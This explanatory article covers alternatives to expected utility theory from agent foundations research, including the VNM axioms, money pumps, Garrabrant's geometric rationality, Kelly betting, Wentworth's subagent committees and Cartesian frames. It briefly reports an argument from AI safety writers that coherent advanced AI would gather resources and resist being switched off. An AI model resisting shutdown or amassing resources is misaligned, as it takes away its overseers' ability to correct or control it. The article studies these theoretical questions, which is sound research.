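# Alternatives to expected utility theory from agent foundations research: geometric rationality, committees of subagents, and Cartesian frames

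## What does expected utility theory assume, and what does each alternative drop?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research, the field that tries to ensure that advanced AI systems pursue goals that are good for people. Its researchers work with mathematics and philosophy more than with existing software, and they study what it means for any system to have goals, weigh options, or reason about a world it is part of. Much of the work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Soares and Fallenstein set out a research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014).

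Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of the field to computer chess before Claude Shannon. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible games. No computer could carry out that search, but programmers now had a definition of the problem their shortcuts were meant to solve. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar definition for intelligent action in general.

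The obvious candidate was the expected utility maximizer, an agent that works out what would follow from each available action and takes the one with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein considered this specification incomplete because it leaves open which actions count as available and how to work out the results of an action the agent will not take. Still, a well-known theorem supported the model, as did an argument that agents who depart from it lose things they value.

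### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery, in this literature, is any probability distribution over outcomes. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a job application; a slice of cake for certain is a lottery with one outcome. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery X is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

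Here o ranges over the outcomes and p(o) is the probability of o under X. An expected utility maximizer has a single utility function and ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates the calculation with fruit. Someone values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. A stranger offers to take one apple from her and flip a coin, giving her an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, more than the one apple she gives up, so she should accept.

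In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences have this form. Their conditions are called the VNM axioms. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Thornley (2023), gives a version with four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that always has to choose something can still violate this condition, because, as Thornley points out, indifference is only one way to lack a preference. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. But if she is choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Her preferences are then incomplete, because she is not indifferent between the two options either.

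Transitivity requires that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who breaks this rule. He cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and when two cups taste the same, he prefers the one with less sugar. So he prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he likes sweet coffee, so he prefers three to one.

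Independence requires that if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, then it also strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for any third lottery Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a guest prefers tea to coffee, and her host will flip a coin and make cocoa if it lands heads, or whatever she asked for if it lands tails. She should ask for tea, because her request affects what she gets only if the coin lands tails.

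The last axiom, continuity, excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Suppose someone prefers a week at the sea to a week at home, and a week at home to a broken leg. Continuity implies that they would risk the broken leg for the week at the sea if the risk were small enough, and would stay home if it were large enough. Someone who would accept no risk of the injury, however small, violates the axiom.

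According to the VNM theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as an expected utility maximizer. If the agent leaves even one pair of lotteries unranked, no utility function fits. When one does fit, its scale and zero point are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each doesn't change the preferences. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has any such numbers in its head. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. The administrator's decisions will fit some consistent price per life, even if he thinks it indecent to put a price on a life and never does so.

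### The money pump

The theorem gives no reason to expect that a powerful AI system would satisfy the axioms. Writers on AI safety have relied on coherence arguments for that. They argue that an agent that does not act like an expected utility maximizer will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available plan. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would not do this, so it will look like an expected utility maximizer. Many of them also infer that such an agent would probably gather resources and resist being switched off.

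Yudkowsky's example of a dominated strategy is a money pump, a series of offers that an agent accepts one at a time and that together leave it worse off. A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and she accepts each time. She ends up with a mushroom slice, as she would have without trading, but has a penny less.

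A customer who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this. She can see that if she takes the onion slice she will go on to swap it for mushroom, which she likes less than pineapple, so she buys the pineapple slice and stops there. Gustafsson responds with a different series of offers, in which the payment comes first and accepting any offer ends the trading. In a pizza version, the seller first offers to let the customer pay a penny and keep her mushroom slice. If she declines, he will offer to swap it for onion, and if she declines that too, for pineapple. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take the pineapple, so the second offer is a choice between onion and pineapple, and she would take the onion. The first offer is then a choice between mushroom less a penny and onion. If her preference for mushroom over onion is worth more than a penny, she pays, even though refusing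 all three offers would have left her with both the slice and the penny. Foresight does not help her here, because the loss comes from the cycle in her preferences.

The money-pump argument works against cyclic preferences. The owner of the wedding album has no cycle for a seller to exploit, and an agent can violate independence without having one, so each of these violations needs its own argument. Gustafsson offers one for each axiom. He finds his arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, while for continuity he has only something that is almost a money pump. But Thornley points out that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume the agent's preferences are already complete. Thornley also thinks the pump for completeness fails, which would leave the other three relying on an assumption that Gustafsson's pumps don't establish.

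Thornley's broader complaint, which gives his post its title, is that no theorem establishes what coherence arguments need. The VNM theorem does not mention dominated strategies. The well-known Dutch book arguments, about bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. One commenter objected that by this standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, since nobody has proved that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem hold everywhere. Thornley replied that he was using earlier authors' definition of "coherence theorem", and that no theorem meets it. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes the general claim more precise and offers a proof that it is false.

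Gustafsson wants to show that certain preferences are irrational, and he holds that the likelihood of meeting an exploiter does not matter for that purpose. It does matter for AI safety, which needs a forecast about AI systems. If neither training nor deployment ever penalizes a particular inconsistency, the mere possibility of a money pump is weak evidence that the inconsistency will disappear.

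### What the alternatives give up

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, rejects independence. In *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational* (2022), he treats a married couple as one agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to take the offer if it comes and otherwise to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the more likely case.

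To illustrate the reversal with invented scores, suppose Alice rates Atlanta at 0.9 and the other two places at 0.3, while Bob rates Atlanta at 0.1, Boston at 0.5 and California at 1. The couple maximizes the product of their two expected scores, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. If they choose only between the two cities, Boston wins by 0.15 to 0.09. With an 80 percent chance of California and Atlanta as the fallback, Alice gets 0.42 and Bob 0.82, for a product of about 0.34. With Boston as the fallback, they get 0.30 and 0.90, for a product of 0.27. Mixing the same California prospect into both options has reversed the preference, which independence forbids. The couple still won't pay a penny to switch to Boston after the job falls through, because they are updateless, meaning they keep to the policy that looked best before the news came. Garrabrant's definition still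 includes the ordinary maximizer, as the case in which a single utility function has all the weight.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, dropped completeness. The agent in *Why Subagents?* (2019) will not trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, but it will trade either for a pizza with both. Wentworth models the agent as a committee of two subagents, each with its own utility function. One cares about pepperoni and the other about mushrooms, and the committee makes a change only if neither objects. He argues that any preferences without cycles can be represented by such a committee. The model does not include lotteries, and Wentworth only conjectured that it could be extended to uncertain outcomes. He had also claimed that such an agent need not follow dominated strategies, but he withdrew that claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

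Unlike both proposals, Cartesian frames keep the four axioms. They change another assumption of the usual model of choice, that there is a fixed line between the agent and everything else. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty with this assumption using two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change, smaller than it and made of the same materials. The best-developed theory of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have tried to formalize such failures and prove that they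 occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a table. The rows are the acts open to an agent, the columns are the states its environment might be in, and each entry is the possible world that results from that act and state. Every frame has a boundary between agent and environment, but a theorist can use several frames with different boundaries. For example, the agent might be a corporation in one frame and its sales department in another, where the other departments are part of the environment.

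The entries of a Cartesian frame are usually worlds, so the frame contains no preferences and can neither satisfy nor violate the VNM axioms. Expected utility can be added to it. In one of the paper's examples, the entries are values instead of worlds. A driver values a seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and a highway at 5 in any weather. The frame doesn't include probabilities for the weather, but if we add them and make all three kinds equally likely, the highway has the higher expected value, 5 against about 4.3.

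### Partial coherence, and a test for alignment results

An agent can fall short of expected utility maximization, and so be only partly coherent, in three largely unrelated ways. One is to break a single axiom systematically, as Alice and Bob do. They follow an exact rule, so anyone who knows it can predict what they will do.

Another agent may satisfy all the axioms only approximately. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. In his example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and a long list of proposals, including a dialysis machine that saves three lives for $100,000, a $10,000 hygiene course that is expected to save a hundred, and a liver transplant that saves one child for $1 million. If he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life except a few items he overlooks in haste, he is close to a maximizer, and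 his errors follow no pattern.

The agent may instead be coherent within some contexts or parts but not across them. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. No single ranking of the two cities can include both preferences, though each is coherent on its own.

The third condition can become a case of the first when the states are described differently. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route of arrival. This removes the conflict but leaves the agent with incomplete preferences, because it can never trade one of these states for the other. Enough redescription removes every inconsistency, since any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history highest, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced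 AI?* notes. Gustafsson's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. Without some restriction like this, a claim that an AI system is or is not coherent has no content.

These distinctions matter for alignment results, meaning proofs or experiments that support the conclusion that a certain kind of agent behaves safely, for example by letting people shut it down. For such a result to carry over to partly coherent agents, its premises must allow the way those agents depart from the axioms. A theorem that assumes all four VNM axioms does not apply to Alice and Bob. It also matters whether the conclusion weakens gradually as the premises fail. The VNM theorem's conclusion does not, because an agent that violates independence in one choice out of a thousand has no exact utility representation, and the theorem doesn't measure how close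 the agent comes to having one. A safety guarantee that failed at the first inconsistency would be of little use for a system that is only close to coherent.

Has anyone shown the result in a system whose preferences emerged from training and were not written down by a designer? Soares and Fallenstein divided formal understanding into a precise statement of the problem and an account of why a practical system can be expected to solve it. They thought that account would have to wait for practical smarter-than-human systems, but experiments on today's trained networks can at least begin to supply it.

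## What is geometric rationality, and how does it relate to Kelly betting?

Alice and Bob chose where to live by multiplying their expected scores. In his late 2022 series of posts, *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant argued that the same operation lies behind several separately developed methods. These are Nash bargaining, which settles disputes; Kelly betting, which sets the size of a bet; Thompson sampling, which learns by trial and error; and "(arguably) Bayesian updating", the standard way to revise beliefs. On his account, each maximizes the geometric expectation of something.

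An ordinary expectation is a weighted sum. The geometric expectation of a quantity is the product of its possible values, each raised to the power of its probability:

G(X) = Π x^p(x)

Here x ranges over the possible values of X, none of which may be negative. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a shopkeeper ends the year with $50 or $200. The ordinary expectation is $125, while the geometric expectation is 50^½ × 200^½ = $100. The geometric expectation never exceeds the ordinary one, and it is zero if X can be zero.

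Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ln G(X) = Σ p(x) ln x, which is the expected logarithm of X. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the option with the highest geometric expectation also has the highest expected logarithm. Garrabrant prefers to talk about the geometric expectation because its units make sense. The geometric expectation of wealth is measured in dollars, while the expected logarithm is measured in log-dollars, which are hard to interpret.

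Doubling every value doubles the geometric expectation without changing how the options rank, but adding a constant can change the ranking. A sure $110 ranks above the shopkeeper's coin flip, which has a geometric expectation of $100. If we also count another $1,000 he has in the bank, the flip ranks higher, with a geometric expectation of about $1,122 against $1,110.

### Bargaining over who you are

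The series begins with a question about fairness. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) imagines someone who has forgotten who she is and must choose on behalf of everyone she might be. A utilitarian would maximize the average of people's expected utilities, weighted by her probability of being each person. An egalitarian would maximize the lowest expected utility. Both need a common scale for comparing people's utilities, which the VNM theorem doesn't supply. If Cookie Monster's utility rises enormously with each cookie, the utilitarian gives him nearly everything. The egalitarian instead devotes nearly everything to Oscar the Grouch if his utility can never rise above a tiny fraction of a unit.

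Garrabrant's alternative is to take the geometric expectation over people of each person's ordinary expected utility:

Π E[u_i]^w_i

where w_i is the probability of being person i. Changing the scale of Cookie Monster's utility multiplies the score of every option by the same number, so it has no effect on the choice. The weights and the zero points still matter.

Maximizing the product of people's utilities is Nash bargaining when each person's zero is the disagreement point, meaning what they would get without a deal. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on a split, and each values money in proportion to its amount. If neither gets anything without a deal, they maximize x(100 − x), where x is the first person's share, and take $50 each. If the first person could walk away with $40, they maximize (x − 40)(100 − x), and she gets $70.

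Garrabrant shows that if some option gives everyone more than zero utility and the group can choose by lottery, this solution is in a sense both utilitarian and egalitarian. We can rescale each person's utility to equal 1 at the geometric optimum. If another option then had a higher average utility, 1 + ε, the group could mix in a small probability δ of that option. Near 1, ln u is almost equal to u − 1, so the average logarithm would rise by about δε, and the starting point would not have been the optimum. No option can therefore have an average above 1, so the geometric optimum is utilitarian in that it maximizes average rescaled utility. It is also egalitarian in that it maximizes the lowest rescaled utility, because raising the lowest above 1 would also raise the average above 1.

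The result shows only that some scale makes the two rules agree. We find that scale by first solving the bargaining problem, so the result gives no independent evidence of how much Oscar's happiness should count relative to Cookie Monster's.

### Sizing a bet

In 1956 John Kelly proposed a rule for gamblers who expect to bet many times. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone offers even odds on it, so that a winning dollar earns another dollar. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads will multiply that wealth by 1 + f or by 1 − f. The geometric expectation of the multiplier is

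G(f) = (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2, and she should stake 20 percent of her wealth each time. The expected logarithm of the multiplier is then about 0.020, so her wealth typically grows by about 2 percent per bet.

Starting from $100, ten all-in bets have an expected value of about $619, against $148 for ten Kelly bets. But the all-in bettor has a 0.6 percent chance of ending with $102,400 and a 99.4 percent chance of ending with nothing. A Kelly bettor who wins six times out of ten, as she typically would, ends with $122. If she instead stakes 40 percent each time, twice the Kelly amount, the expected logarithm of her wealth falls by about 0.002 per bet, and her wealth tends to shrink even though every bet is in her favour.

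For other odds, where a winning bet earns b dollars per dollar staked and the chance of winning is p, the Kelly stake is (bp − (1 − p))/b. The numerator is the expected profit per dollar, so gamblers remember the rule as edge divided by odds.

Most defences of this rule rely on a long series of bets, but Garrabrant's applies to a single bet. Before the coin lands, he says, the gambler has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. If each owns a share of her $100 in proportion to its probability and bets that share on the outcome it will see, $60 goes on heads and $40 on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

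If the bookmaker pays only 95 cents on a winning dollar, betting on both sides becomes wasteful. With $60 on heads and $40 on tails, she ends up with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. Under the Kelly formula, she bets $17.89 on heads and nothing on tails. She still ends up with $117 after heads, but now has $82.11 after tails, so one self is better off and neither is worse off. Garrabrant finds this bet by having the two selves Nash bargain, with having no money as the zero point and their probabilities as weights. The product they maximize is the geometric expectation of her wealth.

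The argument assumes that a merely possible self has a claim to some of the money. Someone who maximizes expected wealth would reject that premise, since moving a dollar from the tails self to the heads self gives it to the one more likely to exist.

### Hypotheses that bet against each other

Kelly betting is closely connected to Bayes' rule, and the connection appears when Kelly bettors trade with each other. Suppose two Kelly bettors, Dana and Erik, have $100 each. Dana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and Erik thinks it is 0.4. They can buy rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't.

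A Kelly bettor in such a market divides her money between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to her probabilities. The prices do not affect the split, because they only add a constant to her expected logarithm. So Dana spends $70 on rain tickets and $30 on dry ones, while Erik spends $40 and $60. The two have $200 between them, enough to back 200 tickets of each kind. They spend $110 on the 200 rain tickets, so the price is $0.55, the average of their beliefs. (This is an arithmetic average, unlike logarithmic pooling, which comes up later in connection with neural networks.)

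| | Belief in rain | Wealth before | Wealth if it rains | Wealth if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.7 | $100 | $127.27 | $66.67 |
| Erik | 0.4 | $100 | $72.73 | $133.33 |

After rain, Dana holds 0.636 of the money and Erik holds 0.364. An onlooker starts out thinking Dana's and Erik's views equally likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply each view's prior probability by the probability of rain under that view, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Her probability for Dana's view becomes (0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.636, the same as Dana's share of the money. The shares also match her updated beliefs after a dry day, when Dana holds one third and Erik two thirds.

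Garrabrant applies this to a single mind. A person who is unsure which of two hypotheses is true can treat them as bettors whose money is her credence in them. Each hypothesis controls a share of her resources equal to its probability, and gains or loses influence according to how well it predicts. He calls this respecting your epistemic subagents. If Dana and Erik maximized expected wealth, Dana would buy only rain tickets and Erik only dry ones, and one day's weather would leave one of them with all $200. This would be absurd as a rule for beliefs. Rain is less than twice as likely on Dana's view as on Erik's, so one wet day is no reason to discard his view forever.

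Garrabrant also values that, under Kelly betting, it does not matter where we draw the line around an agent. Suppose Fatima has $200 and assigns rain a probability of 0.55, and an outsider offers everyone even odds. Under Kelly betting, Fatima stakes $20 on rain. Dana stakes $40 on rain and Erik stakes $20 against it, so together they also have a net $20 on rain. If all three instead bet everything on the outcome they thought likelier, Fatima would stake $200 on rain, while Dana's and Erik's bets would cancel out. Garrabrant compares the all-in rule to majority voting, where a faction can gain by redrawing the districts, and Kelly betting to proportional representation.

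### Updating and exploring

Bayes' rule can also be derived without a market. Garrabrant asks which new beliefs would maximize the geometric expectation of the probability they give to the true world, where the expectation uses the old beliefs. With no new information, the answer is to keep the old ones. (Maximizing the ordinary expectation would put all the probability on the single likeliest world.)

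Suppose a forecast gives sun 50 percent, cloud 30 and rain 20, and then we learn that it won't rain. Setting the probability of rain to zero makes the product zero whatever probabilities we give sun and cloud, so Garrabrant caps the probability of rain at a small number and lets the cap shrink toward zero. For each small cap, the best beliefs keep sun and cloud in the ratio five to three, so in the limit they become 62.5 and 37.5 percent, as Bayes' rule requires. He admits that this is a roundabout way to reach a familiar rule. The method is more useful when the new information isn't an ordinary observation, such as learning that two events are independent.

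Thompson sampling is a method for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. Each round, she draws one hypothesis at random from her current beliefs, takes the action that would be best if it were true, and updates on the result. She therefore picks each option with the probability she assigns to its being the best.

In Garrabrant's version, v_i is the probability that machine i is best, and the player chooses the probability a_i of playing each machine to maximize Π a_i^v_i. The solution is a_i = v_i, by the same math used to divide Dana's money between tickets. If the values of v are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, she plays the three machines with those probabilities. If she maximized the ordinary expectation, Σ v_i a_i, she would play the first machine every time.

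The difference matters when acting on a false belief prevents you from correcting it. Suppose a walker is 60 percent sure that wolves live along a path that is in fact a safe shortcut. If she always acts on the more likely hypothesis, she never takes the path and never learns the truth. A Thompson sampler takes it 40 percent of the time at first, and more often after each safe trip. This only works if she can survive being wrong. Garrabrant's model assumes a fixed, bounded reward in every round and good feedback about it, so it doesn't cover a walker who might be killed.

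Thompson sampling has another weakness, which a suitcase with a six-digit lock illustrates. Each round, a right guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. Passing is clearly the sensible choice, but a Thompson sampler keeps guessing because, under each hypothesis about the combination, the best action is to enter that combination. Garrabrant's answer was that the hypotheses could instead bargain directly over rewards, an idea that reappears later in a proposal called Geometric UDT. This requires a zero point for each hypothesis's rewards. Thompson sampling avoids that requirement by bargaining over probabilities, which already have a zero.

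The geometric formula also doesn't explain why Thompson sampling learns so well. The method has solid theoretical guarantees, but *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) says that how it balances exploration and exploitation is still "a mystery".

### Who ends up with the money

The standard argument for Kelly betting is that, as the number of bets grows, the probability that a Kelly bettor ends up richer than someone using a substantially different strategy approaches 1. The logarithm of a bettor's wealth after n bets is a sum of n terms, one for each bet. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches the expected logarithm, which Kelly betting maximizes.

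That can take a while. If a cautious friend stakes 10 percent on the same coin instead of 20, the Kelly bettor has only about a 70 percent chance of being ahead of the friend after 100 flips, and about a 94 percent chance after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance with the Geometric Mean Strategy*, a paper in *Management Science*, makes the same point about business ventures and other risky investments, where the long run "can be quite long".

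Garrabrant suggests that natural selection may have favoured geometric maximizers for the same reason. As evidence, he mentions that people are risk averse and tend to match probabilities, guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. He concedes that some of his arguments are weak and that he hasn't studied the data closely. Even if he is right, evolution would explain why people have these inclinations but would not settle whether they should act on them.

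The economist Paul Samuelson had made a similar objection decades earlier. He accepted that the Kelly bettor almost surely wins in the long run, but denied that everyone should therefore bet that way. Samuelson (1971) argued in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* that the strategy need not maximize expected utility, or even come close, for someone whose utility isn't logarithmic. In the coin example, someone who cares only about expected dollars should stake everything on every flip, however many flips remain. Someone with the utility function −1/wealth, who fears poverty more than the Kelly bettor does, should stake about 10 percent of their wealth. Samuelson repeated the argument in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), while granting that the log maximizer will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet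 my own tastes for risk".

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) give a general explanation of how a strategy that almost surely loses can maximize expected utility. They study investors whose willingness to risk a given share of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are. Over a long horizon, such an investor's expected utility comes almost entirely from one atypical pattern of luck, and she invests like a Kelly bettor who expects that pattern. The gambler with utility −1/wealth bets as if the coin landed heads 55 percent of the time instead of 60. If her utility were the square root of wealth, she would bet as if it were 69 percent. These patterns become vanishingly rare as the horizon grows, but the utility at stake in them grows fast enough to compensate. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people ought to let such unlikely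 events decide how they invest.

Kelly bettors can still lose most of their money through bad luck. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation of 1,000 investors who each start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, all with a 14 percent edge. The median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269, but 13 percent failed to finish ahead and the unluckiest was left with $18. Betting half the Kelly amount reduced the median to $8,043, but fewer than 5 percent of those investors failed to finish ahead. Ziemba, who recommends Kelly methods to professional investors, considers Samuelson's objections theoretically correct but treats them as reasons to use the rule carefully. He denies that its defenders ever claimed it was best for every utility function.

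### Where is zero?

A geometric maximizer's choices depend on where the zero of the scale is set. Dollars and probabilities have a natural zero, and neither can fall below it in these examples, but the VNM theorem leaves the zero of utility arbitrary.

Even when outcomes are amounts of money, it isn't obvious which amounts to use in the geometric expectation. A coin flip that pays either one cent or $100 has a geometric expectation of $1. If the calculation includes $1,000 in savings, the same flip adds about $48.81. Kelly bettors count total wealth, but it isn't always clear whose wealth to count. Garrabrant considers a donor with $100 who wants a large charitable fund to prosper. Her money is such a small part of the fund that the logarithm of the fund's value is practically a straight line over the range she can affect, so she should stake it all on any favourable bet. But if the whole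 fund consists of donations like hers, and every donor bets everything on the same flip, one tails leaves the fund with nothing.

In Nash bargaining, the disagreement point serves as zero. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so a deal in which the parties lose 3 and 4 would score 12 and beat one in which they gain 2 and 5. The parties therefore have to exclude such deals before multiplying. With three flatmates, the disagreement point also depends on what the other two do if one refuses. They might still rent together, or all three might live alone.

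Bargaining between groups is harder still. Suppose two teams each score an option by multiplying their members' gains. To bargain with each other, they subtract from each team's score what it could achieve without the other team, then multiply the results. Because of the subtraction, this product generally differs from the product of all the members' gains, so the teams may choose an option that their members would not choose if they bargained as one large group. Counting Dana and Erik as one bettor or two doesn't change the bet, but this doesn't hold for bargaining in general.

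The result also depends on which parts of an agent get their own factor in the product. Garrabrant imagines someone who is two thirds devoted to saving the world and one third to playing video games. She might be in any of five worlds, and her efforts to save the world do five times as much good in world five as in world one. If a single part of her wants to play as much as possible across all five worlds, she works full time in worlds three, four and five and plays full time in the other two. But the self who wants to play in world five may get nothing out of games played in world one. If each world's game-playing self gets its own factor, she doesn't work at all in world one, and she works half, two thirds, three quarters and four fifths of the time in worlds two, three, four and five.

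The agent adds up benefits within each factor, letting one possibility gain at another's expense, but bargains between factors. Garrabrant has no general rule for where to draw this boundary. Utility monsters return if the factors are too large, while factors that are too small might lead an agent with ten desires to choose among them at random and never maximize anything.

Some goals, such as maintaining a healthy body temperature, don't fit the scheme easily because more isn't always better. Multiplying the temperature T by 74 − T gives a score that correctly peaks at 37 degrees Celsius, but one of the factors is negative when T is below 0 or above 74. At the end of the series, Garrabrant acknowledged that he had no complete theory and that one of the flaws he had passed over was where the zero points come from.

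### Kelly betting is still expected utility

A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so she maximizes expected utility with the utility function u = ln(wealth). As long as her wealth stays between two positive limits, she satisfies all four VNM axioms. If ruin is possible, she violates continuity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and she won't accept any chance of ruin, however small. Apart from that case, her behaviour gives no reason to look for an alternative to expected utility theory.

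The geometric expectation alone therefore can't be what sets Garrabrant's proposal apart. Any agent that maximizes the expectation of some utility function u also maximizes the geometric expectation of e^u, so every expected utility maximizer fits that description. His proposal departs from the theory when it takes a geometric expectation of ordinary expectations, as Alice and Bob do. The logarithm of their score is

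ln E[u_Alice] + ln E[u_Bob]

Each logarithm here applies to an average over outcomes. A Kelly bettor instead takes the logarithm of each outcome and then averages, so her score for a lottery is a weighted average of the scores for its outcomes. The couple violate independence because their score is not such an average.

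## Is it irrational to prefer a coin flip to both of its outcomes?

Garrabrant's post on the VNM axioms turns the couple's rule into a definition. Take a set of utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution P over them. An agent is geometrically rational if, for some choice of P, it ranks every lottery L by

V(L) = Π E_L[U]^P(U)

where the product runs over the utility functions U and E_L[U] is the expected utility of L according to U. This is the formula he used for someone who has forgotten who she is, now applied to the preferences of one agent. Garrabrant meant the definition for that post only and did not think it good enough for general use.

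Suppose this time that Alice scores Atlanta at 1 and both Boston and California at 0.4, while Bob scores Atlanta at 0.2, Boston at 0.6 and California at 1. If Alice and Bob have equal weight, V ranks each option by the product of their expected scores.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 42% Atlanta, 58% Boston | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
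| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.437 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.368 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but it would rather draw lots than have either city for certain. If q is the chance of Atlanta, the product of their average scores is (0.4 + 0.6q)(0.6 − 0.4q) = 0.24 + 0.2q − 0.24q², which peaks at q = 5/12, or about 42 percent. The gain comes from multiplying the two averages, because one of the resulting terms pairs Alice's score for Atlanta with Bob's score for Boston, whose product is 0.6, although they will never live in different cities.

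An expected utility maximizer can't prefer a coin flip to both of its outcomes. The expected utility of a mixture lies between the expected utilities of its outcomes, so it never exceeds both. Independence also rules the preference out directly, because if Boston is better than Atlanta, then a 58 percent chance of Boston and a 42 percent chance of Atlanta must be worse than Boston for certain. The couple therefore violates the axiom even before California is considered.

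However the draw turns out, they will live in a city they rank no higher than Boston, and they could have had Boston for certain. Many theories that give up independence don't allow this preference. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post that argues for dropping the axiom, lists several, including John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982). That theory gives outcomes more or less weight depending on their rank, and under it a gamble is never better than its best possible prize.

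Still, the preference is familiar. A parent with one car and two children may want to toss a coin rather than choose which child gets it. Academian, a pseudonymous defender of independence, replied that a parent who counts as indifferent in the VNM sense may still like the coin toss a little, though not enough to give up any chance of something important. That may be true of the car, but it doesn't fit Alice, whose expected score rises from 0.4 to 0.65 when the couple draws lots.

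The possible job in California reverses the ranking of the two cities, as it did with the earlier scores. With these numbers, Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of an offer passes one in twelve, far less than 80 percent. Garrabrant takes it as clear that the couple would accept the job if it were offered. By his formula, though, they would do slightly better, at 0.441, if they turned it down about one time in nine and went to Atlanta anyway.

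### Paying twice to end up where you started

Suppose the couple's original plan is California if possible and otherwise Boston. Before the employer decides, a broker offers to change the fallback to Atlanta for a penny. They accept, since 0.437 is higher than 0.368. Then the job falls through, and the broker offers to change Atlanta back to Boston for another penny. If they now compare only the two cities, 0.24 is higher than 0.20, so they accept again. They have paid two pennies to return to their original plan.

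In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved a general result behind such examples, and *On The Independence Axiom* sets it out. An agent that makes decisions in stages is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plans it makes. It is a consequentialist, in the decision-theory sense, if each choice depends only on what can still happen. An agent with both properties must satisfy independence, so Alice and Bob cannot have both.

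Garrabrant has them give up consequentialism. They are updateless, meaning they still take into account the worlds in which Bob got the job, so they refuse the second trade. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar policy, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent picks the best plan for the whole decision tree and sticks to it.

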